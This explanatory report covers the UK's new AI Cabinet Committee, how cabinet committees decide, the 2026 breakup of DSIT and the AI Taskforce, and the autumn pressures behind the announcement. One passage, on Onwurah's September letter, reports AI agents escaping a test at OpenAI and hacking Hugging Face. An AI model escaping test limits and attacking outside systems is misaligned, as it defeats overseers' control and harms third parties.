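# The UK's AI Cabinet Committee, announced by Andy Burnham in November 2026

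## What a cabinet committee is and how it takes decisions

On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new cabinet committee on artificial intelligence, which he will chair. That day he also gave evidence for the first time to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and he wrote to them about AI that evening. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states that the AI Cabinet Committee's aim is "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely".

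The announcement repeatedly refers to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI building more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham explained the second term to MPs by reading from a letter by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. AISI considered it highly uncertain whether AI development would go that far. Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The official release refers more loosely to systems that could build themselves "without human control". That is not quite the same as "without human involvement", since a company could remove its staff from the work and still be able to stop it.

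### Why cabinet committees exist and who sets them up

The Cabinet is the group of senior ministers, chaired by the prime minister, that takes the government's main decisions. A cabinet committee is a smaller group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government as if the full Cabinet had taken them. These committees are meant to reduce the burden on Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says in its explainer *Cabinet committees* that governments have used them since the early 20th century.

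The fullest official account of how cabinet committees work is the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Manual* (2011), a guide to existing conventions with no legal force of its own. New Zealand's manual inspired it, Gordon Brown commissioned it and David Cameron's government finished it, according to the Institute for Government's *Cabinet manual*. Some of its detail is dated because officials wrote it for a coalition whose deputy prime minister came from a second party. Each government may also arrange its own collective decision-making, so Burnham's committee could depart from the usual procedure described below.

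The prime minister decides which committees exist. He also picks the chair, the members and the terms of reference (the written statement of what a committee covers), with advice from the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. Some committees outlast several governments, while others are set up to deal with particular events. Boris Johnson set up two for Covid-19, and Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, set up one for the Middle East in May 2026. In September 2026 Burnham cut the number of committees and sub-committees from 12 to seven, as Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported. He abolished the Digital and Technology Committee, among others, which left no cabinet committee with a specific brief for science or technology.

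The prime minister also decides who sits on each committee. The Institute for Government thinks the choice may reflect a minister's standing with the prime minister as much as the minister's policy area. In May 2026, under Starmer, Darren Jones sat on 11 of the 12 committees and sub-committees, though he did not run a large department. Starmer chaired or co-chaired all seven he sat on, so it is not unusual for Burnham to chair a committee he has chosen to join. His chairmanship does signal that the committee is a priority. The Institute for Government has advised new ministers that a committee's effectiveness depends on the personal relationships between its members and the importance the prime minister attaches to it.

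### Why the decisions bind every department

Cabinet committee decisions are binding because of collective responsibility, the rule that ministers must publicly support and carry out decisions taken by the Cabinet or its committees. Under the Cabinet Office's Manual, a decision binds all ministers, including those who were absent or disagreed. For example, a health secretary who does not sit on the AI Cabinet Committee would still have to carry out its decision on AI in hospitals. In return, ministers can argue freely in private before the decision.

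Ministers are responsible for making their own departments carry out a committee's decisions, and must report back on progress if colleagues need to know. A committee has no authority over the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which are separate from the UK government and outside its collective responsibility.

A prime minister can grant exceptions to the rule. On 28 August 2026 Burnham (2026), in *Assisted Dying*, told ministers that they could vote as they wished on a bill to legalise assisted dying, but that collective responsibility would apply to all other government business. Collective responsibility is a convention that holds when the prime minister is strong enough to enforce it, and ministers have sometimes broken it. In March 2019 eight cabinet ministers voted against a government motion to ask for more time before Britain left the European Union, and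 one of them, Andrea Leadsom, kept her post as leader of the House of Commons. The Institute for Government counted this among several occasions when ministers under Theresa May defied the government and went unpunished.

### From proposal to decision

Departments handle routine business themselves. Under the Ministerial Code of 2010, the rules of conduct for ministers, a question had to go to Cabinet or a committee if it raised major issues of policy, was of critical importance to the public, or caused a dispute that departments could not settle. According to the Better Government Initiative's *Cabinet Government* (2013), ministers had for a decade or more read this as a duty to seek colleagues' agreement to any significant change of policy, even one that affected only their own department. By that standard, most significant AI policy would need colleagues' agreement, since it tends to affect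 business, security and public services at once.

Suppose a minister wants to require AI developers to give the government early access to new models. Under the Cabinet Office's Manual, the minister's officials first discuss the proposal with every department that has an interest, and with the Treasury if it would cost money. If the Treasury objects, the proposal must record the Treasury's position in words it accepts. Other ministers will not agree to the spending unless Treasury ministers are content, which gives the Treasury something close to a veto. If the plan might end up in court, the minister normally consults the Law Officers, the government's legal advisers, before asking for a decision.

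The minister then submits a paper, which should be short and set out the proposal's benefits, drawbacks, risks and cost, and the decision ministers need to make. The Cabinet Secretariat, the team of civil servants that supports the committees, can refuse a poor paper, replace it with its own note or attach a cover sheet on the main issues. Senior officials from the departments concerned may meet beforehand to identify likely disputes. Members should have the final paper at least 48 hours before the meeting.

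Committee meetings have no quorum, and the chair decides whether to go ahead. A minister who can't attend may send a junior minister if the chair agrees, though the prime minister can rule this out for particular committees. Few officials attend, so that ministers can speak frankly. The Manual does not provide for a vote. The chair sums up at the end of the discussion, and that summary becomes the committee's decision. This gives the chair a good deal of power over the outcome, especially when members are divided.

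The Secretariat writes the minutes and should circulate them within 24 hours, without first clearing them with the chair. The minutes record the main points and the conclusion, but generally don't attribute remarks to anyone except the chair and the minister who introduced the item. Ministers then have another 24 hours to correct factual errors.

Committees take most decisions by letter, in a process called a "write-round", and these decisions have the same force as those taken in a meeting. The minister making the proposal writes to the chair of the relevant committee, copying in its members and the prime minister, and normally gives them at least six working days to reply. Colleagues who object write back to the chair. The Secretariat then tries to broker an agreement, and if it fails, the chair can call a meeting. Once the replies are in, the chair writes to the minister to confirm whether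 there is collective agreement and on what conditions.

Write-rounds can be slow. In June 2026, *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays* (PoliticsHome) reported that Starmer's government was considering changing them. A few days later, the minister responsible, Nick Thomas-Symonds, told Parliament that the options were still being analysed (*Collective Responsibility*, 2026). Burnham's government has not announced a result.

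A minister who loses the argument has limited scope to appeal. The Cabinet Manual's passage on disputes with the Treasury allows an issue to go to the prime minister "or, if he or she so decides, to Cabinet". The prime minister also controls the Cabinet's agenda. If another minister chaired the committee, an appeal would put the case to someone new. But the prime minister chairs the AI Cabinet Committee, so the defeated minister would have to ask him to reopen his own summing-up.

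Former ministers have criticised how this formal process works in practice. In interviews with the Institute for Government, two of them called cabinet committees a "waste of time". John Healey, who served under Tony Blair, remembered very few committees where ministers took decisions that had not essentially been prepared in advance, and David Hanson, a former Northern Ireland minister, thought the real decisions "were being made somewhere else". The Institute itself says committees can be places for detailed discussion or rubber stamps, depending on the prime minister. These are the recollections of a handful of politicians, but they come from more than one party, and they are a reason not to infer much about a committee's influence from its formal powers.

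### What the government publishes

The public usually learns about cabinet committees from the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership*, which names each committee's chair and members and gives its terms of reference, often in a single sentence. Such a short entry gives little indication of what a committee will decide. In the May 2026 version, the Digital and Technology Committee had four members: the prime minister, the chancellor, the science secretary and Jones. Its entire remit was "to consider matters related to digital transformation and technology".

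Governments also tend to be slow to publish and update the list. Starmer's government published its first list three months after the 2024 election and then did not update it for about a year. No list came out between November 2020 and October 2021, although the press reported new committees during that time. The Cabinet Office last updated the current list on 23 September 2026, more than two months before Burnham announced the AI Cabinet Committee.

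Almost everything else stays confidential, including ministers' opinions and the letters they exchange in a write-round. Under the Manual, ministers should not disclose the level at which they took a decision, so the new committee could decide an AI policy without anyone outside government learning of its role. The government also keeps details of the procedure confidential. When an MP asked in February 2025 whether the write-round process had changed, the Cabinet Office minister Abena Oppong-Asare (2025), in *Government Departments*, declined to give details, citing the need for a "safe space" for collective decisions.

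### Bodies that a cabinet committee resembles

Cabinet committees are different from Parliament's select committees, in which MPs or peers scrutinise government but take no government decisions. For example, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, scheduled a hearing in September 2026 on the closure of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the committee had no say in whether the department closed.

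A taskforce is a unit that works on a particular job. Burnham launched one, the AI Taskforce, in July 2026 to carry out his AI agenda. The launch release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, cites the Vaccines Taskforce as a model. The AI Taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. That may give him influence over other departments, but a taskforce, unlike a cabinet committee, cannot commit them to a policy.

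Ministers also meet in looser groups outside the cabinet committee system. Starmer's mission boards, on subjects such as growth and clean energy, were one example. The Institute for Government could not at first see how they differed from cabinet committees. In November 2025 an MP asked why the boards were missing from the official list of cabinet committees. Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Mission Boards*, replied the next month that they had become forums for delivery that included experts from outside government.

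A regulator, by contrast, applies the law to companies using powers that Parliament has given it, and ministers do not direct its individual cases. The Competition and Markets Authority, for example, enforces competition and consumer law. Starmer said in March 2026 that his government had told the authority to be "all over any price gouging" during the Iran war. A prime minister can press a regulator in this way, but the regulator decides for itself whether a company has broken the law.

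### The Liaison Committee

Starmer made that remark to the Liaison Committee, whose members are the chairs of the Commons select committees. Most select committees follow a single department, but a prime minister answers for the whole government, so the Liaison Committee lets MPs who specialise in different fields question him together. Ministers are accountable to Parliament for collective decisions, including those of cabinet committees, and they usually give evidence when a select committee invites them. Prime ministers now do this routinely. In the transcript of the March session, the Liaison Committee's *Work of the Prime Minister* (2026), the chair, Meg Hillier, described Starmer's appearance as one of his "regular visits".

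Twelve MPs took part that day, and the transcript records 107 questions on subjects ranging from household energy bills to missile defence. The MPs had told Starmer beforehand that they wanted to discuss the international situation. The Liaison Committee cannot overrule a prime minister and has no right to see a cabinet committee's papers. It can get answers on the record and ask for more in writing. In March, for example, Starmer offered to send figures on military recruitment. The government published Burnham's letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), on its website a few hours after his first session.

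## Who ran AI policy in Whitehall from 2021 to the summer of 2026

Responsibility for AI in Whitehall, the UK government's central departments, changed hands several times in the five years before Burnham announced the AI Cabinet Committee. In 2021 the business department and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) shared it through a joint unit, the Office for AI. They published a ten-year National AI Strategy that September, but neither had authority over the other departments that would have to carry it out. The cabinet committee most clearly concerned with AI had a much wider remit.

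### The National Science and Technology Council

Boris Johnson set up the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet committee that he chaired, in June 2021. Its job was to consider how Britain could gain a strategic advantage through science and technology, so AI was one of many subjects it could take up. A new Cabinet Office unit, the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, supported the council. Johnson put Sir Patrick Vallance (now Lord Vallance), then the government's chief scientific adviser, in charge of the unit.

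Liz Truss dropped the council in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak restored it that autumn and chaired it himself. Starmer did not keep it, and by May 2026 the nearest equivalent was his Digital and Technology Committee.

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee examined the council in its August 2022 report, *Science and technology superpower: more than a slogan?* Peers liked the idea of leadership from the top of government but found it unclear how the council and its supporting office fitted in with existing bodies such as UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. They also complained of too many strategies with too little follow-through. The council was barely a year old, so the peers were judging its design more than its results. The council's papers were confidential, like those of any cabinet committee, so its effect on AI policy is still hard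 to assess.

The lists of cabinet committees that governments published in these years include no committee solely on AI. Burnham's is probably the first, although a short-lived one could have existed in the long gaps between lists. Sunak's government had an inter-ministerial group on AI by February 2024. Such groups help departments coordinate, but they do not normally take decisions that bind the whole government.

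### DSIT and the AI Safety Institute under Sunak

Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. Its remit was to drive economic growth and make the UK a science and technology superpower, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, an explainer from BCS, the professional body for computing. DSIT absorbed the Office for AI and the strategy unit Vallance had led. For the first time, one secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, was responsible for AI policy.

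Donelan's first big decision was not to legislate. In a white paper in March 2023, she asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, to AI in their own fields, and proposed no new AI regulator. Conservatives have continued to defend this approach. Lord Harper, Sunak's former transport secretary, told the Lords in June 2026 that he still opposed a single AI regulator, and that regulators should balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

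Sunak took a more direct interest in the most advanced models. In April 2023 he announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in June he made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. Hogarth reported to Sunak and Donelan. The government said it was copying the Vaccines Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and Burnham's government cited the same example three years later. The Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. That November, at the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body within DSIT.

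Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse and the use of AI to help make chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The old name is still in use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, used it in a formal question to the government in July 2026 (Lords Whips, *Oral Questions*, 2026).

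Besides testing models, AISI builds tools for understanding what AI systems can do and develops ways to reduce their risks, according to a written answer in February 2026 by Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI is not a regulator and has no legal right to see a company's model, so it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

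Some of them do so before release. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another republished parliamentary record, contains the exchange. Early access lets AISI warn the government about a model's risks before the public can use it, but does not give the government power to stop the release.

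### Starmer's action plan and the missing AI bill

Starmer enlarged DSIT when he took office in July 2024. Kyle took over three teams from the Cabinet Office: the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's website; the Central Digital and Data Office; and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public services. The change was meant to speed up the use of technology across Whitehall and give the sector a single voice in government, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

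Kyle made his first select committee appearance as technology secretary that November, before the Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He told peers that science and technology were "fundamental to this Government's purpose" and that the chancellor had just raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5% in real terms.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was the main statement of Starmer's AI policy. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the government, and ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. They included a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing capacity for AI by 2030 and "AI growth zones", where data centres could get planning permission and electricity more quickly. Clifford then advised Starmer on AI from Downing Street, but DSIT was responsible for most of the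 work. A year later, a minister summed up the plan for the Lords as more computing infrastructure, support for British start-ups and investment in skills.

Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle in September 2025, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 July 2026, less than two weeks before DSIT ceased to exist. When the chair, Chi Onwurah, asked for her most significant achievements, Kendall put support for British AI companies first. She cited a £500 million sovereign AI fund, which invests in them directly, and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026).

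Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but the government passed no such law. The King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said a bill would make the developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. By June 2025 he was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed it until the next session of Parliament at the earliest.

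It did not appear then either. On 16 July 2026, in Starmer's last days as prime minister, a peer asked about AI legislation. The minister replied that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" to make sure that regulation "drives the growth we need to seize the opportunities brought by AI", according to Westminster Brief. That aim differs from placing duties on the companies that build frontier AI, so AISI still depended on the developers' cooperation when Burnham took over.

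### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham appointed his cabinet on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT straight away. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, set out the changes on his behalf in a written statement on 21 July. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that they were to take effect that day "where possible".

The official reason, given in the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, is that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of all future industry, culture and public services, so the work belongs in the departments where it can have the most direct effect. Starmer's government had held the opposite view, that technology needed a department of its own if anyone in Cabinet was to fight for it.

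The fact sheet did not explain exactly how the AI work would be divided. A letter to MPs dated 8 September made this clearer. It came from Louise Haigh, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, the three cabinet ministers who had inherited most of DSIT. Koopman (2026) summarised the letter in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. The table draws on the letter, the fact sheet and City AM's July report.

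| Area of work | New home |
|---|---|
| Overall AI strategy, use of AI in the public sector, AISI | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure, the sovereign AI fund, semiconductors, quantum technology, robotics, science policy, UKRI | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), under Reynolds |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety, cyber security, digital skills, oversight of the technology sector | DCMS, under Nandy |
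| AI Economics Institute | OPMC and the Treasury jointly |

The OPMC was itself new. It brings together No 10, a second prime ministerial office in Manchester called No 10 North, the AI Taskforce and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and Cabinet. Official documents differ slightly on which body is responsible for AI. The fact sheet of 22 July assigns AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, whereas the announcement of the AI Taskforce two days later places AISI in the OPMC. This probably matters little in practice, since the OPMC contains the core of the Cabinet Office and the same minister and official oversee both.

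That official is Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, who leads the OPMC. Haigh provides its political leadership. Burnham made her First Secretary of State (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026) and put her in charge of the Cabinet Office. She had been out of government since resigning as Starmer's transport secretary in November 2024. She returned as the most senior minister after Burnham, and the first person to hold the title of First Secretary since Dominic Raab gave it up in 2021 (Markson, *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*, 2026).

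The title of First Secretary is a mark of rank and does not come with a department. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* described it as a way of showing that a minister is senior to other secretaries of state and one of the prime minister's closest deputies. Haigh also runs No 10 North, which handles devolution and regional growth, so AI is only part of a very large job.

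The minister who works on AI full time is Kanishka Narayan. He had been a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest ministerial rank, at DSIT from September 2025 (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*). Burnham promoted him to minister of state and invited him to attend Cabinet. He is the first AI minister to do so, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ministers who attend Cabinet can take part in its discussions, but they rank below its full members and usually do not run a department. Narayan serves in both the OPMC and BIST, so he works on AI strategy at the centre and on AI investment in the business department. Whether this dual role coordinates that work or just gives him two sets of colleagues to satisfy depends a lot on how well he gets on with Haigh and Reynolds.

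The OPMC had influential supporters. The Institute for Government had proposed such an office in 2024, and its chief executive, Hannah White, called the decision "long overdue". Her colleague Thomas agreed in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, but worried that the changes did not go far enough and warned against a "rebranding exercise". The Institute was praising its own idea, and its praise was for a stronger centre of government, which Burnham could have created without abolishing DSIT.

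### The AI Taskforce

Burnham launched the AI Taskforce on 24 July, with Vallance as chair and Narayan as its leader. Its "fundamental purpose" is to direct and implement the government's AI strategy, according to the launch release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It also leads AI adoption across the public sector. The release describes its overall remit as transforming public services and promoting growth and prosperity across the country.

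The remit Burnham gave the Taskforce in July largely leaves out safety. Narayan mentioned a wish to "secure our country", and the release confirms AISI's move to the OPMC, but it does not put AISI under the Taskforce. Sunak's 2023 taskforce existed mainly to study the risks of frontier AI, whereas Burnham's was meant to get more out of the technology, and his committee has both aims.

The Taskforce has unusual reporting lines. As a unit it reports to Romeo and Narayan, while its chair, Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. It is based with Haigh in the OPMC, but the release does not list her among the people it reports to. According to the fact sheet, a prime ministerial adviser on AI, whom it does not name, would also support the Taskforce.

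Suppose Vallance wanted the Taskforce to concentrate on hospitals and Narayan wanted it to concentrate on small firms. Narayan would have an advantage in day-to-day decisions because the staff answer to him and Romeo, but Vallance could appeal directly to the prime minister. The release does not specify who below Burnham would decide. This arrangement can work well if the two men agree, and they had been ministers together at DSIT until that month. It is less reliable if they fall out or one of them leaves.

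Vallance's position changed too. Under Starmer he had been minister for science, innovation, research and nuclear, with posts in two departments. Burnham gave him the Taskforce job and, at the same time, made him chair of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a development partnership between government, business and universities, so he is not working only on AI. The release describes him as best known for leading the Vaccines Taskforce. This is generous, because although he was behind the idea, Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired the Vaccines Taskforce for most of 2020, when it was signing its main contracts.

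The release's claim that the launch put AI "at the very centre of government" for the first time is also an overstatement. Johnson had chaired a cabinet committee on science and technology with a supporting unit in the Cabinet Office, and Hogarth had reported to Sunak. Burnham added an AI strategy unit inside the prime minister's own office and an AI minister at the Cabinet table.

### Objections in the Lords and the government's replies

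Before the government confirmed the changes, Startup Coalition, which lobbies for start-ups, and the technology trade association techUK told Burnham that breaking up the department was "the wrong change at the wrong time", City AM reported. They expected the break-up to slow the work of AISI, the sovereign AI fund, UKRI and digital government.

Clement-Jones raised the same four subjects in the Lords on 21 July through a private notice question, the procedure for urgent matters. He asked what assessment the government had made of DSIT's abolition and what it would mean for each body. The four bodies had all belonged to one department and were now going to three. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that the question put the new government under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science.

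Peers worried mainly about lost time. One called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time", and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI". New departments have to move staff, budgets and computer systems before they can work normally, and AISI has to keep up with companies that release new models every few months.

Replying for the government, Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, argued that science and technology should not be "an isolated issue" and that the changes would create "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework". Reynolds said on BBC radio that putting research together with business and trade would help turn British inventions into products. These are reasonable arguments for the new structure, but in City AM's report neither of them said how long the move would take or what would happen to AI work in the meantime.

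People also disagreed about the motive. People familiar with the discussions told City AM that the idea started inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. No 10 and DSIT refused to comment. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said civil servants at the centre had "always been a bit annoyed" about losing the digital teams in 2024. That might help explain why the Cabinet Office wanted AI back, but not why the Government Digital Service, the most prized team it lost in 2024, went to DCMS.

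Johnson also had the more practical objection that science and AI would struggle for attention in a business department that has to deal with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy. Dom Hallas, the head of Startup Coalition, accepted that AI policy seemed to be moving closer to the centre of government, but doubted that splitting it between three departments would make delivery easier. He called DSIT's abolition "clearly a bad thing", but added that if anyone could make up for it in Cabinet it would be Narayan. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes expert opinion as divided and points out that few of Burnham's headline priorities seemed to involve technology.

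Events over the next few weeks partly supported the critics. By early August the Commons committee that had scrutinised DSIT was concerned that ministers' portfolios were still unsettled two weeks after the announcement (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, 2026). Onwurah wrote to the three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would go. The press had already reported much of the answer, but she complained that it "remains unconfirmed" by ministers (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026).

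Ministers replied in the letter of 8 September, admitting that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department seven weeks after the announcement, and that some staff did not know where they would be working. They expected to settle the rest by the end of the month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The delay was a matter of weeks, much less than the year one peer had feared, and the letter at least made clear who was responsible for AISI and overall AI strategy.

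It also confirmed that no single minister was in charge of AI policy as a whole. Haigh's office was responsible for strategy, Reynolds for AI investment and data centres, and Nandy for cyber security and the Government Digital Service, whose work on modernising public services overlaps with the Taskforce's. A plan to put AI into hospitals or job centres could easily involve all three, plus the department that runs the service and the Treasury. Burnham abolished the Digital and Technology Committee that same month, so these ministers would have to settle any disagreement about AI among themselves, in a more general committee or through the prime minister.

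## What led to the announcement, September to 29 November 2026

Burnham's government began the autumn without a cabinet committee for technology, while MPs, campaigners and its own AI experts pressed it to decide how to control AI. Cabinet discussions are confidential, so outsiders can only infer how much any of these groups influenced his decision to create the AI Cabinet Committee. One clue is that the pressure grew sharply in the last week of November.

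### Questions about voluntary commitments

On 4 September Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan about an incident in July, when several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the limits of a test at the American company OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. She asked what companies had to report about such incidents and how sure ministers were that developers tested models properly before release (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still "sufficient in light of this incident", or whether the government was considering new legal duties. The weak point of the policy Burnham had inherited was its reliance on developers' cooperation.

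Onwurah was also worried about Matt Clifford, who wrote Starmer's AI action plan. Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while staying on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA spends public money on cutting-edge research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called his holding both roles "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA's work.

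On 7 September Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee (2026), which scrutinises the business department, complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that it had asked in July for a meeting with AISI and that nobody had confirmed one until that week. The break-up of DSIT, AISI's parent department, may explain some of the delay.

Byrne then wrote to Narayan on 16 September about AI regulation. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) said the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not promise a law or rule one out. He also confirmed that he had not written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, although he had published an article on the subject in *The Times*.

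The denial in the letter suggests that the government had not yet begun a write-round on AI legislation. Narayan also had no obvious committee to write to after Burnham abolished the Digital and Technology Committee that month.

Two days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not let AISI test their latest models, and that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model. Anthropic had previously given AISI early access to Mythos and Fable. If the reports were right, the voluntary commitments lasted as long as the companies wanted them to, which partly answered Onwurah's question.

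Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the issue with Burnham in the Commons after the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's testers. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%. This was his personal estimate, and experts disagree widely about the figure.

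Burnham also promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, so he had an international response to questions about AI safety before he had a domestic one.

### The hearing of 13 October

Byrne's committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened a long-term inquiry into AI on 13 October. Its notice of the hearing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists three panels of witnesses.

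Critics of the industry gave evidence first. They included two former OpenAI employees: Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards. Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, appeared with them. Company representatives followed an hour later: Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind, Rob Sherman for Meta and Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic. Booth-Smith had been Sunak's chief of staff, and Anthropic also had Clifford, another former Downing Street adviser, on its payroll.

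De Zoete appeared last, alongside Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the business department.

The committee summarised the session the next day in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. MPs put this evidence to the four companies and asked how each worked with AISI. Byrne said the committee had heard warnings of "catastrophic risks" and found "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He also said senior officials had admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act".

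Byrne was promoting a new inquiry and had reason to put the evidence strongly, though as a Labour MP he was not speaking for the opposition. His account of what the officials said fits Narayan's letter of three weeks earlier, which had left every option open.

The last panel also showed how awkwardly the government had divided its AI work. MPs needed the head of AISI and officials from two departments to answer questions about AI safety. None of the three witnesses was a minister, and none came from DCMS, which had taken over cyber security.

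The committee planned to compare the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with what it had heard, including how companies test for safety and report incidents. It intends to keep the inquiry open as individual pieces of work finish, so that it can return to questions ministers have not answered.

### The rights groups' letter

On 17 November representatives of ten organisations, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the Open Rights Group, wrote to Burnham to demand an AI bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which consists of MPs and peers, had published a report on AI regulation in September, and the organisations objected to the government missing the 14 November deadline for its reply.

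The groups wanted a law that would place duties on everyone involved in developing or using an AI system, and ban technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. They said an independent regulator would need enough power and money to enforce it. They also asked Burnham to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain signed in 2024, without exemptions that would weaken people's rights.

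The groups were mainly concerned about harm that AI already does. They cited systems that had shut Black people out of housing and welfare, and others that officials had used without proper scrutiny in life-changing decisions about refugees. These problems are very different from agents escaping a test, and a government could do a lot about either kind without addressing the other. AISI could not easily have helped the groups, since Kyle had said in 2025 that it would not focus on bias.

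Burnham had promised in his Labour Party conference speech to be "clear-eyed" about AI's risks, and the groups quoted this back to him. A cabinet committee doesn't meet any of their demands by itself, but it would be an obvious place for ministers to agree on a bill of this scale.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other department. Late on Thursday 26 November, it detected an attempt to break into its systems. The next day it took down most of its online services as a precaution. Kelly (2026) reported in *DWP cyber attack* that the department was working closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security.

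People could not make or update universal credit claims online, use the pensions service, apply for personal independence payment (a disability benefit) or report a death through the "Tell Us Once" system. The department makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day and said these were unaffected. Some claimants told reporters that their money had not arrived, but Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, doubted that the attack was responsible, because the department clears payments several days in advance. The department promised not to penalise anyone who failed to meet a benefit condition while its systems were down. Semblen's *UK DWP takes services offline after cyber incident*, a digest of press coverage, records the effects day by day.

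By 29 November staff could use the internal systems again, but the public could not. The department assigned 600 extra people to answer the phones from Monday and warned claimants about scammers. The universal credit platform came back after six days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026), but pensions and personal independence payment services were still offline on 2 December. The department said it had found no evidence of data loss, though some of the affected systems held personal data.

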